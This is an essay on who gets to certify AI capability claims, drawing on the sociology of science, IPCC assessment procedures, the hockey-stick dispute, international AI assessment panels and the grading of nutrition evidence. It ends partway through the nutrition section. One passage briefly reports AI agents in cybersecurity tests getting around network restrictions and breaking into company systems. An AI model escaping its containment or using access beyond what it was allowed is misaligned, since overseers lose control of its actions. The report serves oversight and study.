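# Who gets to say that an AI capability advance is significant

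## What it takes to declare an advance significant

A capability claim says that an AI system can do a certain thing, and usually also says what that shows. Companies make these claims when they release a model, researchers make them in papers, and journalists pass them on to readers who mostly cannot check them. Those readers rely on a certifier, a person or body whose word others accept as settling whether a claim holds. Several groups want this role in AI, but none holds it securely. Sociologists have studied such contests since the 1970s, mostly in other sciences, and much of what they found applies to AI.

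An AI developer might announce, "Working on its own, our new model has solved a forty-year-old open problem in graph theory. Automated science has begun." This announcement claims that the solution is correct, that the model produced it on its own, and that the advance is significant. No single judge is competent to assess all three claims.

### Correctness, attribution and significance

Is the proof right? A graph theorist can answer that, given time, and so can a program that checks proofs line by line.

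The graph theorist can barely judge how much of the proof was the model's doing. The same proof, word for word, could have come from a model working alone, from one that a mathematician steered away from a dozen dead ends, or from one whose training data included the key step in an obscure paper. Telling these apart requires the prompts, the failed attempts and the training data, and the company holds all of them.

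Whether an AI model's proof of an open problem in graph theory is significant depends on whether it is being judged as mathematics or as evidence about AI. Graph theorists will want to know whether anyone had tried hard to solve the problem or whether it had stayed open for forty years because nobody cared. For judging AI, the theorem's value matters less than what the success predicts about the next hundred problems, and graph theorists have no special insight into that. The proof's correctness, the model's share of the work and the result's importance are also separate questions, since a proof may be correct but mostly human work, or correct and entirely the model's own but of no interest to anybody.

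Disputes can arise even over correctness, which looks like the easiest of the three to judge, because people can disagree about what counts as a mathematical proof. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes VIPER, a microchip developed at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in the 1980s. Its developers set out to write a formal specification of how the chip should behave and prove mathematically that the detailed design met it. The press called the chip mathematically perfect. Computer scientists from Cambridge and from Austin, Texas, then sharply criticised the claim of proof, and a businessman who had invested much of his firm's capital in the technology sued the defence secretary. No court ruled on what a proof is, because the firm ran out of money first.

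When someone calls a machine the best, MacKenzie asks, "Best for whom?" The same question applies when someone calls an advance significant. Supercomputer buyers all wanted speed, but they differed over what "fast" meant.

### The parties and their interests

Seven groups regularly claim the authority to judge AI advances. The table roughly describes each group, and people often belong to more than one.

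| Party | What it knows best | What it wants and stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The training, the failed attempts, the unreleased models | Customers, investors, recruits and influence over regulation |
| Machine-learning researchers | Methods, and the usual ways an experiment flatters a model | Recognition, especially for their own line of research |
| Safety researchers | How models fail, mislead or surprise their developers | Precautions taken in time; signs of dangerous ability also bring their field attention and money |
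| Forecasters | Trends, base rates and past predictions | A reputation for being right, which one bold early call can make |
| Test makers | What their tasks measure and where the scoring breaks | Adoption of their test as the standard |
| Affected professions, such as mathematicians or programmers | What the work consists of and which results matter in it | Better tools, but also the protection of their standing and jobs |
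| Governments | Security consequences, sometimes from secret information | National advantage, public safety and no blame for a missed danger |

A claim can be true even when the person making it has an interest in it, and interests rarely push in only one direction. A company that tells investors its model is a breakthrough may prefer to tell regulators that the same model is an ordinary tool. A bigger problem is that the people with the best evidence on attribution tend to be the ones selling the model, and outsiders see only as much of that evidence as the company shares.

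Claiming that an advance is significant can also help make it so. MacKenzie's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a microchip, which began as a description and became a target that guided investment and engineering. An AI company that persuades investors its method will lead to automated science gets the money to try. MacKenzie adds that many such predictions still fail, because the technology proves physically unworkable or customers don't want it.

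Test makers deserve a longer look, because much of the argument about AI runs through their products. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The systems that matter most in these comparisons are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so membership of the group changes every few months. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how frontier models wear benchmarks out. They write a model's score as

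s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from test questions that leaked into the training data, for instance), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. As B falls the noise grows: halve the validity and the variance of the noise term quadruples.

A test's validity falls as models improve because a question helps distinguish the best models only when its difficulty is close to what they can do. A question that every frontier model answers correctly, or that none does, doesn't help compare them. Leakage lowers validity further. In the model of validity, each question's contribution shrinks in proportion to its exposure and reaches zero when the question has leaked completely. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, about eighteen months after its release.

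Replacing the spent questions requires experts who can write problems at the limit of what models can do. Esposito and Zhang argue that test makers will spend too little on this, assuming that they capture only part of the value a good test has for everyone else. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, which seems reasonable. The evidence that such experts are scarce and costly comes from micro1, a platform that sells their labour and benefits if people believe the claim. Esposito and Zhang also point out that whoever controls the benchmarks gains power over the public story of AI progress.

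### Boundary-work and credibility contests

When several parties claim the same authority, one can win by defining the others as outsiders. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this "boundary-work". Gieryn, a sociologist, studied how scientists publicly draw the line between science and non-science and what they gain from where they draw it, whereas philosophers had spent a century looking for the feature that separates the two.

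The main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had little money and few posts. He competed with the Church and with engineers for public respect. Against the Church, he presented science as empirical and useful, because scientists tested their theories against facts and produced technology, while religion offered comfort. During a dispute in the 1870s over national days of prayer, he encouraged an experiment, which nobody ran, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. Against the engineers, he presented science as theoretical and pure. Many Britons thought the engineers' steam engines and telegraphs owed little to university science. Brewers, in this account, had learned from experience how to make beer but did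 not know why it sometimes went sour.

Tyndall described science as practical when he argued against clergy and as above practical concerns when he argued against engineers. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Science is both, and Tyndall chose whichever description suited his argument. Because both descriptions are true, this kind of boundary-work is harder to spot and rebut than lying.

Gieryn names three reasons a profession may draw a line between science and non-science. It may want to expand into territory that others hold, as Tyndall did. It may want to shut out rivals who claim the same title, as anatomists did in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh when they drove out the phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologist George Combe told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, while his critics replied that an untrained public could not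 follow the finer points. Or it may want to keep outsiders from controlling it. In a 1982 report, the US National Academy of Sciences argued that university research needed no secrecy rules because it was too basic to help the Soviet military, but also that it needed more money because it was vital to American technology.

AI creates opportunities for all three. "That is pattern-matching, and real mathematics needs understanding" draws a boundary, and so does "only people who train large models can judge them". Either claim might be correct, but it is useful to ask whether the speaker would draw the same boundary if it went against their own interests.

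In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) studies what happens to scientific claims after they leave the laboratory and reach courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. People there cannot rerun the experiment, so they use something like a map, with science in one region and pseudoscience or ideology in others, and believe whoever seems to stand in the science region. In a credibility contest, rival parties publicly dispute who should be believed, and each offers its own map. The book's cases include cold fusion and the 1836 competition for the chair of logic at Edinburgh, which Combe entered and lost. Across all the cases, Gieryn finds no stable criterion that separates science from everything else.

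### The experimenters' regress

*Changing Order* (Collins, 1985) explains why even a decent test sometimes cannot settle such disputes. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples that Einstein's theory predicts. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed about seven detections a day, far more than theories of the cosmos could easily account for. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber found fault with all six, and, more surprisingly, his own critics found fault with five of them.

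Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they could tell that a detector was good only if it gave the right answer, which was what they were disputing. Collins called this circular problem the experimenters' regress. He asked the physicists how they decided whom to trust, and their grounds included the size and prestige of a scientist's university, past failures, presentation and nationality. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong. Collins gives much of the credit to one determined opponent, "Q", whose group wrote a forceful negative paper because they believed an ordinary one would have been ignored.

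Calibration can help settle such disputes, up to a point. Weber's critics fed electrostatic pulses into their bars to show that their detectors were at least as sensitive as Weber's, and persuaded Weber to do the same. But this works only if an electrostatic pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would, and Collins notes that Weber could have resisted his critics longer by denying that it does.

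Something similar happens when an outside group tests a model and reports that it cannot do a task. The company replies that the testers wrote poor instructions or allowed too little computing time. Good instructions are those that bring out the ability if the model has it, so failures are easy to explain away. Successes are somewhat harder to dismiss, although a sceptic can say that the answers leaked into the training data, and that dispute may also take a long time to settle. The regress is much less of a problem for a single finished product such as a proof, because anyone competent can inspect it without asking how the model was run. It returns when someone claims that the proof shows a general ability.

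### Kinds of expertise and the certainty trough

When tests do not settle whether an advance is significant, people turn to experts and have to decide which ones to rely on. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) sorts expertise by what a person can do with it. People with contributory expertise can add to a field. Interactional expertise lets someone who cannot do the work talk with practitioners in an interesting way, as a sociologist can after years among physicists. Someone who has contributed to one field and now manages people in a neighbouring one has referred expertise, because they know first-hand what contributing involves. Ordinary members of society have what Collins and Evans call discrimination, a sense of who is honest, who has a stake, and when mainstream scientists have reached a consensus.

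Collins and Evans's best-known example concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep graze and how rainwater behaves on the fells, and they had kept sheep for decades beside the nuclear plant at Sellafield. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the government scientists, though the scientists were reluctant to listen to them.

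Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no more technical authority outside their own specialism than other citizens do. By this standard, a famous physicist who doesn't specialize in language models has no special authority to judge one. For the invented announcement, graph theorists have contributory expertise about the proof, but perhaps none about its attribution unless they have worked with such models.

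Distance from the work also affects how sure people feel. Scientists inside a dispute hear every counter-argument and stay cautious, while those one step away hear a condensed version and become certain sooner. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the makers of nuclear missile guidance systems, describes doubt as lowest among people who are committed to a technology but take no part in producing knowledge about it. The people who produce that knowledge are quite uncertain, because they know how the numbers came about. People who reject the technology, or back a rival one, are very uncertain. In AI, the committed group with the least doubt would include many investors, sales staff and enthusiastic customers.

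The curve is a schematic and has known problems. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found it hard to tell producers from users, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing their own models' shortcomings. Both problems seem likely in AI companies, where the staff who build a model also use it all day, and where outsiders often find its odd failures first. People close to the work know more about how a result came about, but that doesn't reliably make them better critics of it.

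### Does this make truth a matter of power?

This view may seem to imply that whoever wins a scientific dispute decides what is true. If prestige and a forceful paper discredited Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, perhaps the claim was never really tested.

Collins held something like that view at first. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) recalls setting out to prove that the physical world is a social construct and deciding by 1981 that nobody could prove it. Collins kept the methodological rule that a sociologist who asks why scientists came to believe something may not answer "because it is true", since that answer is always available and ends the inquiry before anything has been learned. The rule leaves open whether the belief is true. When detectors picked up a gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins was convinced within days that it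 was real, but as a sociologist still wanted to know why, this time, nobody in the mainstream doubted it.

*How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin 1999) is the main reply to the argument about Weber. Collins has answered that it attacks two claims *Changing Order* never makes, that Weber's critics were irrational and that replication is impossible. Feiten's narrower objection looks right. Physicists who cite a rival's nationality or university have shown that they used unscientific reasons, but scientific ones may still have been available. The Weber case then supports the more modest conclusion that evidence can take years to settle a dispute, and that people meanwhile decide whom to believe on whatever grounds they have.

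Researchers can describe an influence on science without approving of it. Collins and Evans cite research showing that local politics affected what Edinburgh's scientists concluded about the brain in the phrenology years, but remark that nobody would infer that the scientists should have consulted the politicians. They later described their theory of expertise as an argument against both relying too heavily on science and being suspicious of experts without limit.

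Collins and Evans wanted a theory of how to choose experts because political decisions usually have to be made before scientists agree, and someone has to decide which experts to rely on in the meantime. That person must first decide which fields of experience bear on the question, then who is good at them. Collins and Evans write at length about the second step but admit they have almost nothing to offer on the first, beyond observing that their society counts astronomy and not astrology. In AI, the dispute is often about the first step. People may agree that someone is an excellent forecaster or safety researcher but disagree about whether that experience bears on what a model can do.

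## Climate science and its assessment panels

In 1988, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) through two UN agencies to tell them which scientific findings about climate change they can rely on. The IPCC does no research of its own. Every six or seven years, its unpaid authors assess the published research, and delegates from its member governments (195 for most of its recent history) go through the summary with them. Two international bodies now do something similar for AI. Both have copied only parts of the IPCC's procedure, and the IPCC's record gives some idea of what each part is good for.

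### How the IPCC produces a finding

Governments agree the outline of an assessment before anyone starts writing it. According to *Order of Scientific Assessment*, a scholarly chapter on the process, the secretariat then gives governments and other organisations roughly three months to nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses from the nominees based on expertise and a spread of countries and viewpoints. Scientists mostly care about the expertise. The spread matters more to governments, especially poorer ones, which have little reason to trust an account of their own climate written only by Europeans and North Americans.

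The first draft goes to outside experts. Any interested expert may comment, the IPCC (2024) explains, and reviewers for the Fifth Assessment Report declared their own expertise. This does little harm because the authors can judge comments on their merits, though it would be a strange way to choose the authors themselves. A second draft goes to both experts and governments, with a first version of the summary. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and answered 78,007 comments. This review earns the trust of other scientists, including critics, because they have had a chance to object.

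Authors also grade their findings in fixed terms. They rate the evidence and how far it agrees to arrive at a level of confidence. When they can quantify a finding's probability, they use a scale on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it judged this very likely. In 2013 it judged human influence extremely likely to have been the dominant cause, and in 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal. The scale is for officials, who can follow such changes without reading the chapters. It works less well than its designers hoped, since Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that people take "very likely" to mean a probability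 well below 90%.

The authors then condense the report into a Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line, by consensus. Few other scientific bodies have this step. A lead author of the 2019 report on climate change and land, writing in ECO Magazine, called the process gruelling and said it takes five days, and often a sixth, to agree on every word of about forty pages. According to *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens.

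The authors are present and can refuse a sentence that their chapters don't support, but delegates can still cut text. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the text in that part of the summary. His experience may not be typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts and found that approval generally made the summaries longer, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The chapters themselves stay intact, because governments accept them as a whole and do not edit them.

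Approval gains the IPCC the trust of governments, because a delegation that agreed to a sentence can't easily call it propaganda at the next climate negotiation. It also loses the panel some trust among scientists and makes it easier to call the whole exercise political. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientific advisers to US regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), argued that advisers keep their authority by negotiating where science stops and policy begins, and then treating the line as given. The IPCC's promise to be "policy-relevant" but never "policy-prescriptive" is boundary-work of this kind.

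In Madrid in 1995, over Saudi and Kuwaiti objections, IPCC delegates agreed to say in a summary that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the underlying chapter, then revised it to match the summary. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The rules allowed the revision, but it looked bad. Under the present rules, authors may change the substance of an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and must identify the changes in writing (IPCC 2024).

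### The hockey stick

The IPCC's 2001 summary prominently featured a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. The line is shaped like a hockey stick, drifting slightly downward for nine centuries and then rising sharply in the twentieth.

Thermometer records don't cover the past millennium, so Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used natural records, called proxies, such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. They calibrated the proxies against thermometer readings from 1902 to 1980, then used them to estimate earlier temperatures. Their 1998 paper in *Nature* went back to 1400, and their 1999 paper in *Geophysical Research Letters* went back to 1000. They concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium. The 1999 title ended with "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations", and the graph had wide error bands, which a reader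 of the IPCC summary could easily overlook. Mann was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that presented the graph.

Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mineral exploration, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, got hold of the data and tried to reproduce the result. In *Hockey Sticks, Principal Components, and Spurious Significance* (2005) they criticised the way Mann's team had used principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many tree-ring series into a few patterns that account for most of their variation. Analysts normally start by subtracting from each series its own average over the whole period. Mann's team had subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980. Call a series' average over all n years m, and its average over the shorter period c. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the variation that the technique picks up is

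Σ(x − c)² = Σ(x − m)² + n(m − c)²

The last term is close to zero unless a tree's growth in the twentieth century was unusual, in which case it is large. The technique therefore gives more weight to series that already look like hockey sticks. When McIntyre and McKitrick applied it to random series with no underlying trend, the leading pattern was nearly always a hockey stick. They also objected that the leading pattern in the real data came mostly from bristlecone pines in the western United States, which may have grown faster in the twentieth century for reasons other than warmth.

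They were right about the centring. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann (2007) rebuilt the reconstruction to test whether the centring had changed the temperatures, and published their code. With correct centring, the hockey-stick shape dropped from the leading pattern to the fourth, but the temperature curve barely changed as long as the analysis included the fourth pattern. The bristlecone objection was stronger, because without those trees the reconstruction for the early fifteenth century failed its validation test.

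By then the dispute had reached Congress. In 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes demanding their data, code and funding records. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, objected and asked the National Academies to review the research. Two reports came out in the summer of 2006.

A National Research Council committee under the climate scientist Gerald North wrote the report for Boehlert. It had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in four hundred years, and less confidence about the centuries before 1600. It found the thousand-year claim plausible but thought the evidence too weak to support claims about a single decade. It also agreed that the centring was faulty and advised against using the bristlecones. The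 statistician Edward Wegman led the small team that wrote Barton's report. He called McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms "valid and compelling" and concluded that the 1998 and 1999 papers could not support the claim about the 1990s.

North told a hearing that July that his committee did not dispute Wegman's statistics, although politicians treated the two reports as rival verdicts. Wegman's team had examined whether the method was sound, without recomputing the temperatures with a sound one, while North's committee had looked at several other kinds of evidence to assess what the temperatures had been. In Collins and Evans's terms, Wegman had contributory expertise on centring but none on tree rings. He also mapped who had co-written papers with whom and argued that the field reviewed its own members too gently. A journal later retracted a paper that drew on this mapping because it contained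 copied text, which was embarrassing but did not affect the criticism of the centring.

McIntyre and McKitrick had found a real error, but the paper's main conclusion held up. Later reconstructions have mostly supported the sharp twentieth-century rise in the 1999 graph, though several show larger swings before 1900. In 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, a large international group, applied seven statistical methods to a much bigger set of proxies and got broadly the same twentieth-century rise from all of them. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with high confidence that temperatures had risen faster since 1970 than in any other fifty-year period of the past two thousand years.

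### The glacier error and the 2010 review

A worse mistake passed through the IPCC's review. Its 2007 volume on impacts put a very high likelihood on the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate, which is far too soon for that much ice to melt. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the chapter's writers left it in. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, two months after somebody stole and published climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, so few critics were inclined to treat it as a slip.

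The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged that the process had worked well overall. It recommended stronger editors who would make authors deal with serious comments, a policy on conflicts of interest, and clear labels on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also found that some authors had attached high confidence to statements too vague to refute. The IPCC adopted much of this advice. Its decisions from a session in Kampala (IPCC, 2011) cover the review process and the approval sessions, and its rules (IPCC, 2018) include a procedure for correcting errors.

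The glacier passage shows that thousands of review comments don't help if a page's writers don't listen to the few people who know the subject.

### Counting the consensus

Researchers also gauge what scientists believe by counting the papers that accept or reject a claim. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, read 928 abstracts on global climate change for *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004) and found none that rejected the view that humans are warming the planet. John Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause.

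These studies provide good evidence on a narrow question, whether climate scientists are as divided as much of the public believes. They add nothing to the evidence about the climate, since the papers they count mostly rest on the same observations. The opponents Oreskes had in mind were a few prominent physicists, including Seitz, who had disputed the harms of smoking and later the causes of warming. She and Erik Conway traced their efforts in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The physicists could succeed without winning either argument, as long as the question still looked open.

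Some scholars accept the climate science but dislike the emphasis on consensus. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Lessons from the IPCC* (2013), asked whether an assessment has to be consensual to be authoritative and argued for making disagreement visible. Silke Beck, a sociologist, has criticised what she calls the linear model, in which scientists agree first and policy follows from their agreement. If everyone treats the science as deciding the policy, people who dislike the policy have to attack the science. This probably explains why a congressional committee took an interest in principal components, a statistical method, during the hockey-stick affair.

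### Five authors and the Energy Department

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Its five authors were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Roy Spencer and Ross McKitrick, the economist from the hockey-stick dispute. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The five argued that greenhouse gases would probably do less harm than most climate scientists believe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the report to support a proposal to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal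 limits on vehicle emissions were based on that finding.

A report with only five authors is not necessarily wrong. McIntyre and McKitrick were only two, and they were right about the centring. Wright said he had exerted no control over the conclusions. The department invited public comments, though only after publication, and these were damaging. The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply of over 400 pages, in which more than 85 researchers judged the report biased and full of errors. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, complained that the five had taken a single figure from the supplement to one of his papers to suggest that models exaggerate warming, when the paper had found that most past models predicted it accurately.

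The National Academies funded their own assessment and completed it that September after about six weeks of work. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that stronger evidence now supported it, and that the harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

Meanwhile two advocacy groups had sued. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires government committees to have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the act. The department had not denied the allegations of closed meetings, closed records and a lack of balance, so the violations were "established as a matter of law" (quoted in Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*). Young found no persuasive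 evidence that anyone outside the department had violated the act. His ruling concerned how the department had assembled and used the group, and he did not have to decide whether the five were right about the climate.

Jasanoff's idea of civic epistemology, the habits by which a country's public tests claims to knowledge, helps explain why the case took this form. Americans tend to test experts through open records and lawsuits, while the British have relied more on the standing of trusted individuals.

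The EPA still repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, although critics of the five-author report had won on the science and on procedure. The agency did not rely on that report, and argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise rules based on the finding. A month earlier, the Trump administration had announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, whose summaries American delegates had approved line by line for decades. Approving a finding makes it awkward for a government to disown it later, but does not prevent it from doing so.

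### The same model applied to AI

The older of the two AI bodies came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, to chair an international report, which appeared in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, where most of the companies the panel has to understand are based.

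| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess published climate research | Synthesise research on general-purpose AI, with a focus since 2026 on emerging risks | Synthesise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Selection | Governments and organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau chooses | The UK chose the chair, who leads a writing team of over 30 | The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist; the General Assembly appoints 40 experts for three years |
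| Control of the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The writing team decides; government nominees only advise | The 40 members decide |
| Pace | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with short briefs in between |
| Access to data | Mostly public papers and data | Public research and what companies disclose; companies also review drafts | Public research, company disclosures and outside investigations |

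Neither AI body lets governments approve its text, which saves years but gives up the influence over governments that approval provides. This choice was contested at the UN, where developing countries wanted more say over the panel and richer ones resisted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. There was wider agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet by Oweke's count, four of the panel's forty members work primarily for large US technology firms.

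The two bodies are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act well but may be too late by the time they have it. Agreement between the two bodies therefore counts for somewhat less than two separate judgements.

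*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the panel unfavourably with the IPCC. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it has published no declarations of members' interests. Its mandate includes documenting disagreement, yet it presents a broad consensus without explaining who disagreed about what. This is the same complaint Hulme made, and it seems fair. The Safety Report at least has a written rule that authors can note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Tucker and colleagues also ask for calibrated language. The panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is hard to refute, like the statements the 2010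 review criticised.

### Speed and private evidence

A common objection is that reviewing the literature is too slow for AI, particularly when much of the evidence is inside companies. Slowness and lack of access to evidence are separate problems, and slowness is easier to solve.

Literature reviews can be quick. The National Academies needed about six weeks, and the UN panel wrote its first report in the three months after its first meeting. The IPCC takes so long mostly because of the scale of the job, the rounds of review and the approval process. Planners of AI assessments recognized early that some reports could be faster. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) proposed a slow, broad UN process alongside a faster annual one led by independent scientists, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested half-yearly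 reports, with special ones on urgent topics.

The UN panel has since tried an urgent brief. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its brief on the break-ins on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". Two months is fast for an international body, but Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Even after two rounds of review, the IPCC's report still contained the wrong glacier date.

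Private evidence is a harder problem. McIntyre and McKitrick found the centring error because they could eventually examine the data, and Wahl and Ammann could use the data to show how little the error mattered. Outsiders can't examine an AI company's training records or failed runs unless the company agrees. The UN panel concedes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relies on evidence from or close to developers without explaining how it corrects for this. A faster review wouldn't help, because it could still cover only what somebody has disclosed.

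The panel had more evidence for its September brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as well as on both companies' disclosures. This suggests a division of labour in which investigators with access establish what happened and a panel judges what it means alongside other research. That arrangement depends on companies giving investigators access, or on laws that require them to. Outsiders can rerun many of the tests themselves on a publicly released model, but not on an unreleased one. By the time a panel has assessed the published evidence on an unreleased model, the company may already be using that model's successor.

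## Dietary advice, weak evidence and industry money

Nutrition researchers publish most of their evidence, so outsiders can check far more of it than of an AI company's unreleased tests. But experts who have read the same studies of red meat give the public opposite advice, and people on both sides have taken money from the food industry. The experts disagree mainly about how much evidence it takes to justify advice, and less about what the studies found.

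### Why diet is hard to study

Heart disease and cancer take years or decades to develop. To find out whether meat causes them, researchers would ideally have thousands of randomly chosen people eat less of it for twenty years and compare their deaths with everyone else's. Nobody has run that trial. It would be expensive, participants drift back to their old habits, and they would know whether they were eating meat. The closest substitute is probably the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of a low-fat diet. After three years, the women on the diet were eating only 1.4 fewer servings of meat a week than the others.

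Most of the evidence therefore comes from cohort studies, in which researchers ask people what they eat and then follow their health. People who eat a lot of meat may also smoke more or exercise less, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. Whatever they miss, which they call residual confounding, can make a harmless food look harmful. Faulty memory usually has the opposite effect. In the simplest case, where people's errors are random,

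observed effect = true effect × V/(V + E)

where V is the real variation in how much meat people eat and E is the variation that reporting errors add. If V and E are equal, the effect looks half its true size. Nobody knows how far confounding and bad memory cancel out. Eating less meat also means eating more of something else, and beans are unlikely to have the same effect as white bread.

### Two ways to grade the same studies

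Medical panels often use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one, and reviewers then raise or lower the rating. Qian, Riddle and colleagues (2020), in *Red and Processed Meats and Health Risks*, argue that GRADE suits drugs but not diets, because long trials of diets are rarely possible. They prefer NutriGRADE, a points-based version modified for nutrition.

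| | GRADE | NutriGRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High for trials, low for observational studies | The same for both; the total score decides |
| Relative risk that earns extra credit | Below 0.5 or above 2 | Below 0.8 or above 1.2, comparing the highest and lowest consumers |
| Industry funding | Not a separate criterion | Costs points |
| Evidence that meat raises the risk of type 2 diabetes | Low for unprocessed red meat, very low for processed meat | High for red and processed meat |

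In fourteen cohort studies with 669,530 participants, eating three fewer servings of processed meat a week was associated with a 22% lower risk of diabetes. Under GRADE, this evidence starts with a rating of low, and the association is far too weak to raise it. The reviewers then lowered the rating to very low, partly because results varied between studies. Qian and colleagues reply that such variation may be real, since people in different countries eat different things in place of meat.

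Other ratings fall in between. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, a Burden of Proof study, rated the evidence linking such meat to diabetes, heart disease and two cancers as weak, at two stars out of five. *Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat and the Association with Cardiovascular Disease* rated the evidence linking processed meat to heart disease and stroke as moderate. Dietary advice therefore depends largely on which grading system is used.

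### The 2019 red-meat guideline

NutriRECS is a research group that set out to write dietary advice using the methods of clinical guidelines. Its panel on meat had 14 members from seven countries, three of them from outside medicine and health care. The organisers asked candidates about conflicts of interest over the previous three years and turned one away. They drew on five new systematic reviews, four about health and one about how people feel about eating meat.

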